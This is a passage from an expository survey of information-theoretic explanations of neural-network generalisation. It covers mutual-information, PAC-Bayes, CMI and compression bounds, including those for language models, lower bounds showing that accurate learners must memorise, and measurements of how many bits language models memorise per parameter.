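The last layer of a network trained in the usual way often retains enough information to reconstruct the original image, which is a problem for this argument. Achille and colleagues responded in 2019 by defining effective information, the information about the input that survives small changes to the weights. They imagine adding noise to the weights with covariance βF⁻¹, where F is the Fisher information, so weights that have little effect on the output receive more noise. The effective information is the mutual information between the input and the resulting noisy activations.

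For a unit that computes T = wx, noise of variance β/F in w becomes noise of variance βx²/F in T. Halving F doubles this variance, which makes it harder to recover x from T. Achille and colleagues derive an approximate version for whole networks, in which lowering F reduces the effective information that the activations hold about the input. Together with the earlier argument, this suggests that networks with little information in their weights are effectively invariant to nuisances.

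This result depends largely on the definition, which excludes any information that the imaginary noise would hide. Achille and colleagues say that the trained network cannot access the remaining information about nuisances. But that information is still in the real activations, and another network trained on them might be able to extract it.

### The PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck

Wang and colleagues revived the claim of two phases using weights instead of activations. Their objective is the average training loss plus β I(W;S), a choice they justify with a bound on the generalisation gap. For I(W;S), they use the squared-distance estimate from the discussion of mutual information. To avoid storing the full Fisher matrix, they calculate it as

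(n/T) Σ_t (Δ·g_t)²,

where Δ is the change in the weights from an early stage of training, g_t is the gradient on a small batch, and T here is the number of batches.

Wang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST, using linear, tanh, ReLU or sigmoid activations. In all four cases, the estimate rose sharply and then declined slowly. Networks with more layers went through both phases faster. Late in training, the estimate sometimes rose again, which the researchers interpret as overfitting.

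The formula would produce a similar curve even if the network lost no information. The estimate starts near zero because the weights have barely moved from the reference point. It rises as they move away, then falls as the network fits its training data and the gradients shrink. If Δ doubles while the gradients fall to a tenth of their size, the estimate drops by a factor of 25. The phases don't depend on the activation function, which answers one of the objections to the original experiments, but they are weak evidence of compression.

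The results with random labels are mixed. The estimate of I(W;S) rose as Wang and colleagues corrupted more of the CIFAR-10 labels, as it should. But when they used more images with entirely random labels, the estimate fell, although the network still fitted nearly all the labels. Memorising more random labels requires more information, so the true I(W;S) should have risen.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks with their objective. A VGG image network trained this way reached 80.19% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.03% for plain stochastic gradient descent and 78.95% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On CIFAR-100, it reached 56.47%, compared with 52.07% for plain stochastic gradient descent and 52.34% with dropout. Their method adds noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards the values they had early in training. Either could improve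 accuracy on its own, so the gains don't show that the network did better because it stored less about its training set.

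## Generalisation bounds based on information in the weights

Penalising I(W;S) makes sense if training procedures that store less about their training sets have smaller generalisation gaps. Xu and Raginsky proved a version of this claim. For any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the expected gap is at most

√(I(W;S)/2n),

with I(W;S) in nats. The average is over training sets and training runs, so a single network can do worse.

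### The mutual-information bound

The proof compares two ways of pairing weights W with a training set S. In a matched pair, W comes from training on S, while in a mismatched pair it comes from training on a different set from the same source. For each pair, g is the true loss of W minus its average loss on S. The average of g over matched pairs is the expected generalisation gap. Over mismatched pairs the average is zero, because W was not trained on S and S therefore acts as a test set.

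1. For any distributions p and q and any function F, KL(p‖q) ≥ E_p[F] − ln E_q[exp(F)]. If p describes matched pairs and q mismatched ones, KL(p‖q) is the mutual information. Setting F = tg for a positive number t gives I(W;S) ≥ t × gap − ln E_q[exp(tg)].
2. In a mismatched pair, g is the chance error in an average of n independent losses between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits ln E_q[exp(tg)] to t²/(8n).
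3. Therefore I(W;S) ≥ t × gap − t²/(8n) for every t. The right-hand side is largest at t = 4n × gap, where it equals 2n × gap². Rearranging gives the bound.

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 1,000 nats limit the expected gap to 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Storing every label in a random ten-class set takes about 115,000 nats, which gives a bound of 1.07. This bound is vacuous because an error rate can't rise by more than 1. The actual gap in the random-label experiment was about 0.90. The inequality also gives a lower bound on the information stored. A procedure with an average gap of 0.14, like the small Inception network's gap on true labels, must store at least 2 × 50,000 × 0.14² = 1,960 nats.

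*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that I(W;S) is infinite for ordinary deterministic training on continuous data, which makes the bound vacuous. Bu and colleagues avoid this in some cases by bounding the generalisation gap by the average of √(I(W;Z_i)/2) over the training examples Z_i. If W is the mean of 100 draws with no added noise, each I(W;Z_i) is 0.005 nats, so the gap is at most 0.05 for any loss between 0 and 1.

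A bound on the average gap also allows a large gap in some runs. A second theorem by Xu and Raginsky bounds the gap in all but a fraction of runs. With 1,000 nats of information in the weights and 50,000 training examples, it limits the gap to 0.89 in 95% of runs, compared with 0.10 on average.

They also discuss an idealised procedure that, for a given prior P, draws the weights from the distribution minimising C_β, the penalised loss from the discussion of description length. For losses between 0 and 1, its expected gap is at most 1/(2β), so β = 10 limits the expected gap to 0.05 however many weights there are. But a large β keeps the distribution of weights close to the prior, which can leave the training loss high.

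### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds give a guarantee for one training set. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Choose a prior P over weights before seeing the data and any distribution Q afterwards. Let R̂(Q) be the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and R(Q) their average error on new data. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every Q satisfies

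kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)]/(n − 1).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities R̂(Q) and R(Q). Since kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)², it follows that

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)]/(2(n − 1))).

For example, with a training error of 2.8%, a KL divergence of 5,144 nats, 55,000 examples and δ = 0.025, the simpler formula gives an upper bound of 24.5% on the error on new data, and the original formula gives 16.1%.

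Unlike the mutual-information bound, this one uses quantities that can be calculated from a single training set. It also holds for every Q at once, so Q doesn't have to describe the randomness of training. P can be any distribution that doesn't depend on the training set, but a poor choice makes the KL term large.

The two bounds are related through the KL term. If Q is the distribution Q(W|S) of weights that training produces, this term averages I(W;S) + KL(Q(W)‖P) over training sets, as in the discussion of estimating I(W;S). This follows from writing Q(w|S)/P(w) as the product of Q(w|S)/Q(w) and Q(w)/P(w), then taking logarithms and averaging. The prior that makes the bound tightest on average is therefore P = Q(W), which reduces the average KL term to I(W;S).

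### Optimising the noise

Hinton and van Camp minimised a training loss plus a KL divergence, but they didn't calculate a generalisation bound. Langford and Caruana later calculated one for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy extended this approach to networks with up to 2.4 million weights, trained to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9.

They first trained each network normally until it made almost no errors on the 55,000 training images. They then chose Q as a bell curve with a separate width for each weight, and used gradient descent to adjust its centre and widths to lower the bound. For P, they used a bell curve centred on the random starting weights instead of on zero. This is allowed because the starting weights don't depend on the data, and it means that the bound penalises Q only for how far training moved the weights.

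| Network | Weights | KL (nats) | Original's test error | Noisy copy's test error | Bound for noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

The bounds for true labels are several times the real errors, but well below the 50% error rate of random guessing. The second network has five times as many weights as the first, but its KL divergence is only 1.7 times as large. However, the guarantee covers a noisy copy of the network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. It doesn't cover the original weights, although they stayed close to the centre of Q.

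The random-label result is harder to interpret than it looks. Setting Q equal to P would have given a KL divergence of zero and a training error of about 50%, for a bound of about 51%. Gradient descent didn't get near this solution, and stopped at a Q that still fitted 89% of the random labels and had a KL divergence of 201,131 nats.

### Bounds from compressed networks

A code for networks also defines a prior, in which a network with a codeword of C bits has probability 2^(−C). The resulting bound applies to a single set of weights, without noise. For one network chosen in advance, the probability that the gap exceeds t is at most exp(−2nt²) if losses lie between 0 and 1. Allow each network h a failure probability of δP(h). These add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

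gap ≤ √([C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/(2n)).

With 50,000 examples, a codeword of 10,000 bits limits the gap to about 0.26. The 52.8-million-bit file of the small Inception network gives a limit of 19, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. For the limit to fall below 1, the codeword must be shorter than about 144,000 bits.

Researchers first obtained non-vacuous bounds this way for image classifiers. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, then had to solve three further problems:

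- **Dependence.** The tokens in a text aren't independent, so the researchers treated each document as one example.
- **Unlimited loss.** The loss on a token has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. If the uniform part has a weight of 0.1 and there are 50,000 possible tokens, no token can have a loss above 18.9 bits.
- **Size.** Language models have far more weights than image classifiers, so they needed extreme compression.

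The compression method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights and limits how training can change them. The change to each selected weight matrix is a product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, two matrices with an inner dimension of 4 reduce a million numbers to 8,000. A fixed random projection then generates the entries of these thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers, and only that list, after rounding, counts towards the length of the codeword. The random starting weights and the projection don't depend on the data, so they add nothing to that length.

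The results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, in bits per token, were as follows. Guessing gives 15.62.

| Training method | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The SubLoRA bound is fairly tight, but it applies to a model that Lotfi and colleagues trained from scratch in compressed form. That model is much worse than the ordinary one and often writes ungrammatical text. The bound is vacuous for the ordinary model, whose generalisation we want to explain.

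They also report that larger models have better bounds, which would be surprising if extra weights only helped a model to memorise. Their evidence for this is thin. The four larger models, with 354 to 849 million weights, had bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits, which were slightly better than the smallest model's but did not improve steadily with size. The smallest model had the best bound on how often the correct token is missing from a model's top 100 guesses. The researchers tried fewer settings for the larger models, so better bounds may be possible. More clearly, shuffling the tokens in each training sequence made the bounds worse, so the bounds do depend on structure in the data.

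### Bounds for each token

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* treats each token as an example, which brings the analysis closer to ordinary language models. It bounds how much the average loss would change if each next token were redrawn while the contexts in the training text stayed fixed. A new inequality for dependent data makes the bound tighter because the loss varies less from token to token than its worst case allows.

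For a model with N weights, each stored in b bits, and D training tokens, the central quantity is roughly

𝒞 = (N/D) b ln 2,

the nats in the weights per training token. The paper uses models with about 20 training tokens per weight, a common estimate of the best use of a computing budget. With b = 3, 𝒞 is about 0.1. If V is the number of possible tokens, the bound on the gap has four terms:

- 𝒞 ln V, which is about 1.2 nats for V = 50,000
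- √(2𝒞), or about 0.5, for mixing the predictions with a uniform distribution
- about 0.1 for the damage done by rounding the weights
- about 0.03 for variation in the loss.

For the typical values that the paper uses to illustrate the formula, the total is about 1.8 nats. Adding a typical training loss of about 2 nats guarantees a loss of at most 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. The paper also evaluated the bound for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, stored in 4 bits each, and found that the bound improved with model size. It excluded the 12-billion-weight model, which rounding had damaged too much.

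This guarantee covers a rounded and smoothed copy of an ordinarily trained model, which is much closer to the original than a SubLoRA model is. But it applies only to new continuations of contexts from the training text. It doesn't cover new documents or the quality of text the model generates.

At a fixed number of bits per weight, the two largest terms don't shrink as models grow. To find out whether larger models store less information per token, the paper also estimates how much they store from the area between the learning curve and the final loss. This estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. It gave worse bounds than counting bits for all the models tested, but the trend suggests that it would fall below the bit count for models with more than roughly 20 to 30 billion weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) develops the same idea into a theorem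 that uses the area to bound the description length, and through it the test error.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of active features, about 10,000, instead of on the weights. It bounds the loss at 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, where guessing would give 15.62, and at 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where guessing would give 17.97. Both bounds are about twice the measured loss. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 Small bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

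*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) considers models that grade other models' answers. It freezes a pretrained model and counts only the bits of a small add-on trained for the grading task. The pretrained model can be part of the code because it doesn't depend on the grading examples. The guarantee would not hold if those examples had been in the pretraining data. It also covers only what the add-on learned and doesn't explain why pretraining generalises. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such bounds to another stage after pretraining, in which the model learns from answers that can be checked automatically.

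### Which of two examples was used

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, fix the problem of infinite information by asking an easier question about the training set. Draw 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, a coin toss decides which example goes into the training set. An observer sees all the pairs and the trained weights, and tries to work out the tosses. If Z̃ is the list of pairs and U the list of tosses, the conditional mutual information is

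CMI = I(W;U|Z̃).

In the conditional mutual information (CMI) framework, a fair coin toss picks one training example from each of n pairs. CMI is the information the weights reveal about the tosses, given the pairs. It can't exceed n bits, because there are only n tosses. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most √(2 CMI/n), with CMI in nats. This bound is below 1 if the weights reveal less than about 0.72 bits per pair.

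Suppose a procedure outputs the example at a fixed position in its training set of 50,000. If the examples are continuous, I(W;S) is infinite. But the CMI is only 1 bit, because the output reveals only the coin toss that selected that example from its pair, and this limits the generalisation gap to about 0.005.

CMI is never larger than I(W;S). The weights depend on the pairs and tosses only through the training set, so the chain rule gives I(W;S) = I(W;Z̃) + CMI. But the CMI bound has a larger constant, so it is tighter only if CMI is less than a quarter of I(W;S).

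The CMI bound also limits only the average generalisation gap. Steinke and Zakynthinou consider a procedure that overfits completely with probability p and otherwise ignores its data. Its CMI is about pn bits, so for p = 0.01 the bound is 0.12, even though one run in a hundred overfits completely.

For deep networks, finite information doesn't guarantee a useful bound. With a fixed random seed, nearly every sequence of tosses leads to slightly different weights, so in principle the weights identify all the tosses. CMI is then n bits and the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous.

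### Information in the predictions

The differences that reveal the tosses may be in digits that barely affect what the network does. For example, a classifier might have a single weight w and answer "yes" when its input exceeds w. A training procedure could encode the entire training set in the distant decimal places of w. The classifier could still classify almost every new input correctly, but every bound based on the weights would be vacuous.

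Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, therefore replace the weights with the network's predictions. For each pair, they measure how much the predictions on its two examples reveal about which one was in the training set. If F_i stands for the two predictions and U_i for the toss, the expected gap is at most the average of

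√(2 I(F_i;U_i))

over all pairs, where the information is calculated separately for each fixed set of pairs. Predictions are a function of the weights, so they can't reveal more about the tosses than the weights do. Weights that have no effect on the predictions drop out completely. The measure is also far easier to estimate, because with two classes F_i has only four possible values and U_i has two.

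A network that has memorised random ten-class labels can only guess the labels of examples it was not trained on. In 90% of pairs, it labels only the training example correctly, which reveals how the coin toss assigned the pair. In the other 10%, it also guesses the second label correctly, so its predictions reveal nothing about the toss. The information is therefore 0.9 bits, or 0.62 nats, per pair, which gives a bound of 1.12 on the generalisation gap. The true gap is 0.90.

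Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the bound on networks that generalise well. The bound was non-vacuous for a network with about 200,000 weights trained on only 75 examples to tell 4 from 9 in MNIST. Increasing the network to about 3 million weights hardly changed the results. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained further on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the generalisation gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. If every pair contributed equally, that bound would correspond to less than 0.02 bits per pair.

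Comparing the prediction-based bound with a weight-based one required adding noise to training. After one pass through the same number of CIFAR-10 images, the generalisation gap was about 0.02, the prediction-based bound about 0.1 and the weight-based bound about 0.45. But on MNIST with noisy training, the weight-based bound was better for the first 12 passes, when the prediction-based bound was large even though the gap was tiny.

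These bounds track the generalisation gap well because they measure something close to it, namely whether the network behaves differently on the examples it was trained on. For the same reason, they provide little information about what the weights contain.

### Certifying without explaining

A test set is better than an information bound for certifying that a network works. For Dziugaite and Roy's noisy networks, held-out images gave an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate, compared with 16% to 22% from PAC-Bayes. The prediction-based bound even requires examples that the network hasn't trained on, which could be used to measure the generalisation gap directly. The case for information bounds therefore depends on whether they help explain generalisation.

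One objection to these bounds is that they assume what most needs explaining. A bound shows that a network with a short description will generalise, but researchers find that description after training. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* acknowledges that its argument from learning curves "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". The choice of prior raises a similar problem. The theorem holds whether or not the prior suits real photographs, so it can't explain why the prior built into a standard architecture does.

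The bounds can also rank networks in the wrong order. In Dziugaite and Roy's results, the bound rises from 16.1% for the first network to 22.3% for the second, which is larger, while the test error of the original networks falls from 1.8% to 1.5%.

Dziugaite and Roy reply that an explanation of generalisation must at least imply that the network generalises, which vacuous bounds don't. Their result shows that a large region of good weights not too far from the starting point is sufficient for some generalisation, though they don't claim to explain the full size of the effect. The question of why networks generalise then becomes why gradient descent ends up in such regions, which they leave open.

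The bounds achieve less for language models than for small image classifiers, since the SubLoRA model has more than twice the loss of the ordinary one and may lack the abilities that need explaining. All of these theorems guarantee a small generalisation gap when the weights store little information, but a network that stores a lot may still generalise well.

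## Whether good generalisation requires storing little

Storing little about the training set is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, but it isn't necessary for every learner, as the classifier with its training set hidden in distant decimal places shows. For several simple problems, theorists have proved that no learner can do well on new data while storing little, so information bounds can't explain why those problems are learnable.

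The proofs concern learners with a low loss on new examples, not just a small gap between that loss and the training loss. A learner that ignores its data stores nothing about it and has no gap, but it is useless.

### Thresholds

*Learners that Use Little Information* considers the whole numbers from 1 to N, labelled "no" below some cut-off and "yes" from the cut-off upwards. The learner sees n labelled numbers and outputs a cut-off that fits them all. This is one of the easiest problems in learning theory, and the number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on N. Yet for every such learner, some data source makes I(W;S) at least of order (log log N)/n² bits, which grows without limit as N does.

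To see why, suppose that the largest "no" in the training set is i and the smallest "yes" is j. The learner's cut-off must be above i and no higher than j. For any rule the learner uses to choose the cut-off, we can fix one of the two numbers so that at least ½ log₂ N values of the other each give a different cut-off. If the source picks one of these values at random, we can work out which one from the cut-off.

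The guaranteed amounts are tiny, about 0.00005 bits for N = 2⁶⁴ and 100 examples, because the right combination of examples rarely occurs. The result matters because no fixed number of bits is enough for every N. Livni and Moran later extended it to learners that can output something other than a cut-off, as Livni (2023) notes in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*.

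Conditional mutual information (CMI) still gives a useful bound in this case, because it measures only how much the output reveals about which example of each pair was in the training set. If a learner uses the smallest training example labelled "yes" as its cut-off, its output depends on a single example. Its CMI is then at most log(2n), or 16.6 bits for 50,000 examples, which limits the expected generalisation gap to about 0.02.

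### Averages in many dimensions

CMI fails to explain generalisation in stochastic convex optimisation, where a learner chooses weights w to minimise the expected value of a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Theorists use these problems as a model of deep learning because good algorithms can succeed with far more weights than examples.

Livni uses one of the simplest problems of this kind. Each example z is a list of d numbers, each either 1/√d or −1/√d. The weights w must stay within a ball of radius 1, and the loss is the squared distance between w and z. The best w is the mean of the source, and a natural estimate of it is the average of the training examples.

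Suppose there are 100 examples with a million entries each, and each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average then has a training loss of 0.99 and a test loss of 1.01, so the gap is 0.02. Adding enough noise to raise the test loss to 1.02 keeps the information finite and modest. By the formula for a noisy average, each entry of w still holds about half a bit about the training set, or 500,000 bits in total. The mutual-information bound then limits the gap to 167, although the loss can't exceed 4. Reducing the bound to 0.5 would require noise about 40 times as long as the ball's radius, which would leave w almost entirely noise.

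A learner that always outputs zero would be perfect here and store nothing, but it would fail if the source had a different mean. Livni proves that any learner that works for every source must store an amount that grows with d for at least one of them. If its loss is within about 1/√n of the best possible, the minimum is of order d/n^3.5 bits, ignoring logarithms. This is far less than the sample average stores in the example, and it makes the bound vacuous only when d reaches about n^4.5, or a billion for 100 examples. The same minimum applies to the sum of the information about individual examples, so the refinement by Bu and colleagues doesn't avoid it.

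Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, showed that CMI bounds can fail too. Their examples are lists of random zeros and ones, so long that some positions are zero in every training example. With 10 training examples, each list has 153,600 positions, of which about 150 are always zero. The loss makes gradient descent move the weights at these positions by a fixed step and keep the others close to zero, so the weights show which positions were always zero. A fresh example has zeros in all 150 with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, so an observer can tell which example of each pair was in the training set. With n training examples, CMI is of order n bits, so its bound on the generalisation gap doesn't shrink as n grows, while the true gap falls as 1/√n.

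PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same problem. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights doesn't fix any of these bounds, because noise strong enough to hide the marked positions also makes the loss much worse. But the construction is extreme, since it needs about 4 × 10¹⁸ weights for 50 examples.

### Accuracy requires CMI

Haghifam and colleagues left open whether an algorithm other than gradient descent could avoid the problem. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that none can. They used the same random-sign examples, with −w·z as the loss, and showed that any learner whose loss is within ε of the best possible must have a CMI of order 1/ε² for some source. About 1/ε² examples are enough to learn the problem, so a learner that uses no more data than it needs must reveal a constant fraction of a bit per example. For strongly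 convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, the CMI and the number of examples needed are both of order 1/ε.

This happens, for instance, when w is the average of 100 training examples with a million entries each. Its dot product with a training example is about 0.01, because that example makes up a hundredth of the average. Its dot product with a fresh example is zero, give or take 0.0001. An observer can therefore identify all 100 training examples, even though each has only a slight effect on the loss. Attias and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. An accurate w must point towards the unknown mean, and the learner's only information about the mean comes from the examples, so w also points towards the examples. They also construct an adversary that identifies a constant fraction of the training set while rarely mistaking a fresh example for a training example. Measuring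 CMI one pair at a time gives the same lower limit.

The requirement doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. A learner with more data than it needs can discard the surplus and keep its CMI at about 1/ε². Attias and colleagues also point out that CMI gives near-optimal bounds for many classification problems where the loss counts only whether each prediction is right or wrong. Such a loss ignores small shifts in the output, which reveal the training examples in the convex problems.

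### Attempts to repair the bounds

One reply is to compress the weights before measuring their information. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) project the weights onto a random line, add noise, and calculate the CMI of the result. They then add a correction for any difference between the generalisation gaps of the original and compressed weights. For the problem used by Attias and colleagues, the new bound is 8/√n regardless of the number of weights, which gives 0.036 for 50,000 examples.

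Sefidgaran and colleagues also construct, for any learner, a compressed version with nearly the same average generalisation gap, from which no adversary can reliably pick out a large share of the training set. They conclude that good generalisation doesn't require memorisation. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the original theorem requires the weights to stay within a ball, and the compressed weights can leave it. Their guarantee covers only the gap, and a learner can have a small gap without being accurate. The construction shows that a better information bound exists, but it doesn't show that an accurate learner within the ball can avoid memorising.

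One could also measure less of the learner's output. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, considers an observer who sees only the difference between the losses on the two examples of each pair. The information this observer gains is the smallest of the standard CMI-type measures, but for a class of linear models that includes regularised logistic regression, it must still be of order n bits for some source if the model is to be accurate. In simulations with 50 to 3,000 examples and 64 times as many weights, it was about 0.9 bits per pair. The usual bounds based on this measure were at least 128 times the true gap, and 6,290 times in the largest case.

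These bounds are too large partly because they are scaled by the largest possible loss difference, which is of order one, while the typical difference is only about ε. Rescaling by the typical difference gives a bound of the right size. But in Yueksel's simulations, the typical difference alone, with no measure of information, already gives a bound only 12–13% above the true gap, so the information term adds almost nothing to the explanation.

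| Work | Learners covered | Measures that fail | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learners that Use Little Information* | Those that output a cut-off fitting every label | I(W;S) | N without limit |
| Livni | All accurate learners | I(W;S), in total or per example | d far larger than n |
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent, with or without added noise | I(W;S), CMI, PAC-Bayes | d exponential in n |
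| Attias and colleagues | All accurate learners | CMI, in total or per pair | d of order n² log n |
| Yueksel | Accurate learners with weights in the ball | Information in loss differences | d of order n |

The number of weights, d, that these theorems require has fallen from exponential to proportional in the number of training examples. This makes the hard cases look less unusual, since many deep networks have more weights than training examples. However, d is also the number of independent entries in each example. The cropped CIFAR-10 photographs have 2,352 numbers each and there are 50,000 of them, so a linear model of the pixels is far outside the theorems' range. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so they are not independent entries. Every lower bound in the table concerns the worst source in some family, so a learner suited to real photographs could store less when trained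 on them.

### Rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, makes a different argument for memorisation. Many real datasets seem to contain a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. Feldman argues that the main obstacle to accuracy on such data is the shortage of examples of each rare kind, rather than noise in the labels. He defines a learner as memorising an example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but probably wouldn't after training without it.

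Suppose that 80% of photographs are easy to classify and the other 20% are spread evenly over 10,000 rare kinds. Photographs of the same kind look alike and share one of ten labels, which can't be guessed from other kinds. In a training set of 50,000 photographs, each rare kind appears once on average. About 37% of the kinds don't appear at all, 37% appear once and 26% appear more than once.

| Labels stored for rare kinds | Training error | Test error | Gap |
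|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 0 |
| Only kinds seen at least twice | 6.6% | 13.2% | 6.6 points |
| All kinds seen | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6 points |

Storing nothing about the rare kinds eliminates the gap but gives the worst test error. Storing the labels of the roughly 3,700 kinds seen only once takes about 12,000 bits and reduces the test error from 13.2% to 6.6%.

The benefit depends on how rare the kinds are. If the same 20% were spread over 10 million kinds, nearly every rare photograph in the training set would be the only one of its kind, and new photographs would almost never match one. Storing all 10,000 labels would then lower the test error by only 0.02 percentage points. A learner can't tell from a single odd example whether more like it will follow. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, makes the related point that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable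 during training from useful examples of rare groups. A learner that memorises the useful examples will therefore memorise some mislabelled ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Irrelevant details

In the photograph example, the learner needs to store only a label for each kind and a way to recognise it. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which recognition requires storing nearly everything about many examples, including details that turn out to be irrelevant.

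In one task, each example is a list of yes-or-no features. Every group has a small set of features that are the same for all its members, and the rest are random. Suppose there are 10,000 features, 300 of them fixed, and the learner has seen only one member of a group, so it can't tell which 300 matter. A new member will match the stored example on about 5,150 features and an outsider on about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50, so comparing all the features separates them well. If the learner had kept only 100 features, it would expect 51.5 matches for a member and 50 for an outsider, with a standard deviation of 5, so it would do little better than guessing. The learner has to keep most of the 10,000 features even though 9,700 are irrelevant.

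The requirement falls quickly with more data. After ten examples of a group, only about 19 of the 9,700 random features agree in all ten by chance, so the learner can keep the features that agree and discard the rest. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, quantify this with I(W;S|θ), the information about the sample that remains once the source is known. With n examples of a group, an accurate learner needs about d/4ⁿ bits for this task, up to logarithmic factors and as long as n is small compared with log d. For groups that form bell-shaped clouds of points, the minimum falls only as d/n, so going from one example to four reduces it by a factor of 4, compared with 64 in the first task.

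Feldman and colleagues argue that real data resemble these tasks. Neural networks tend to represent similar inputs as nearby points, so natural data form clusters, many with only a few training examples. Predicting the next word is also a form of classification. The researchers extend their lower bounds to mixtures of clusters, in which the rarest clusters require the most memorisation per cluster. These mixtures are a more plausible model of real data than independent random signs, but the number of bits still depends on the assumed shape of each cluster. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the argument that memorisation is necessary applies to typical datasets.

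### Comparing measures across trained networks

Even if accurate learners sometimes have to store a lot, networks that store less might still tend to generalise better in practice. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of claim by training over 10,000 convolutional networks with systematically varied training settings and comparing more than 40 complexity measures with how well the networks generalised. Some measures looked promising, while others failed unexpectedly.

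A measure can predict generalisation well on average but fail consistently in some settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) therefore examined 24 measures separately in many experimental settings, using 1.6 million comparisons between networks. A measure passes a comparison if it changes in the same direction as the generalisation error. Each of the 24 measures failed every comparison in at least one setting. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. The measures it compares include several based on PAC-Bayes bounds.

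No measure calculated from only the weights and the training set can predict the generalisation gap for every source. Suppose a network fits its ten-class training set perfectly. In one case, its predictions are also correct for all new photographs. In another, the labels of all photographs outside the training set are random. The same training set and weights could occur in both cases, so the measure has the same value, but the gap is zero in the first and 90 percentage points in the second. A measure can therefore succeed only for some kinds of source, and experiments have to establish which. I(W;S) is exempt from this argument only because it also depends on the source.

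## How many bits language models memorise per parameter

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so researchers can measure in bits how much it has retained of a particular text. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025; presented at ICML 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*), Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their method separates the information a model stores about particular texts from what it has learned about language in general.

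### Unintended memorisation

A code built from a model's predictions takes −log₂ p(x) bits to record a text x. If training shortens this code, the weights have gained information that helps to predict x. Some of it, such as spelling and grammar, would help with any text. To exclude that part, Morris and colleagues use a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the data source. The unintended memorisation of x is the number of bits that the trained model saves compared with the reference:

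m(x) = max(0, log₂ p_model(x) − log₂ p_ref(x)).

The value can't be negative, because someone with both models can use whichever gives the shorter code. The underlying theory uses the length of the shortest program that produces x with the models' help, and the code lengths are a substitute that can be calculated. The result is a counterpart of I(W;S|θ), the information the weights carry about the sample once the source is known, but for one model and one text.

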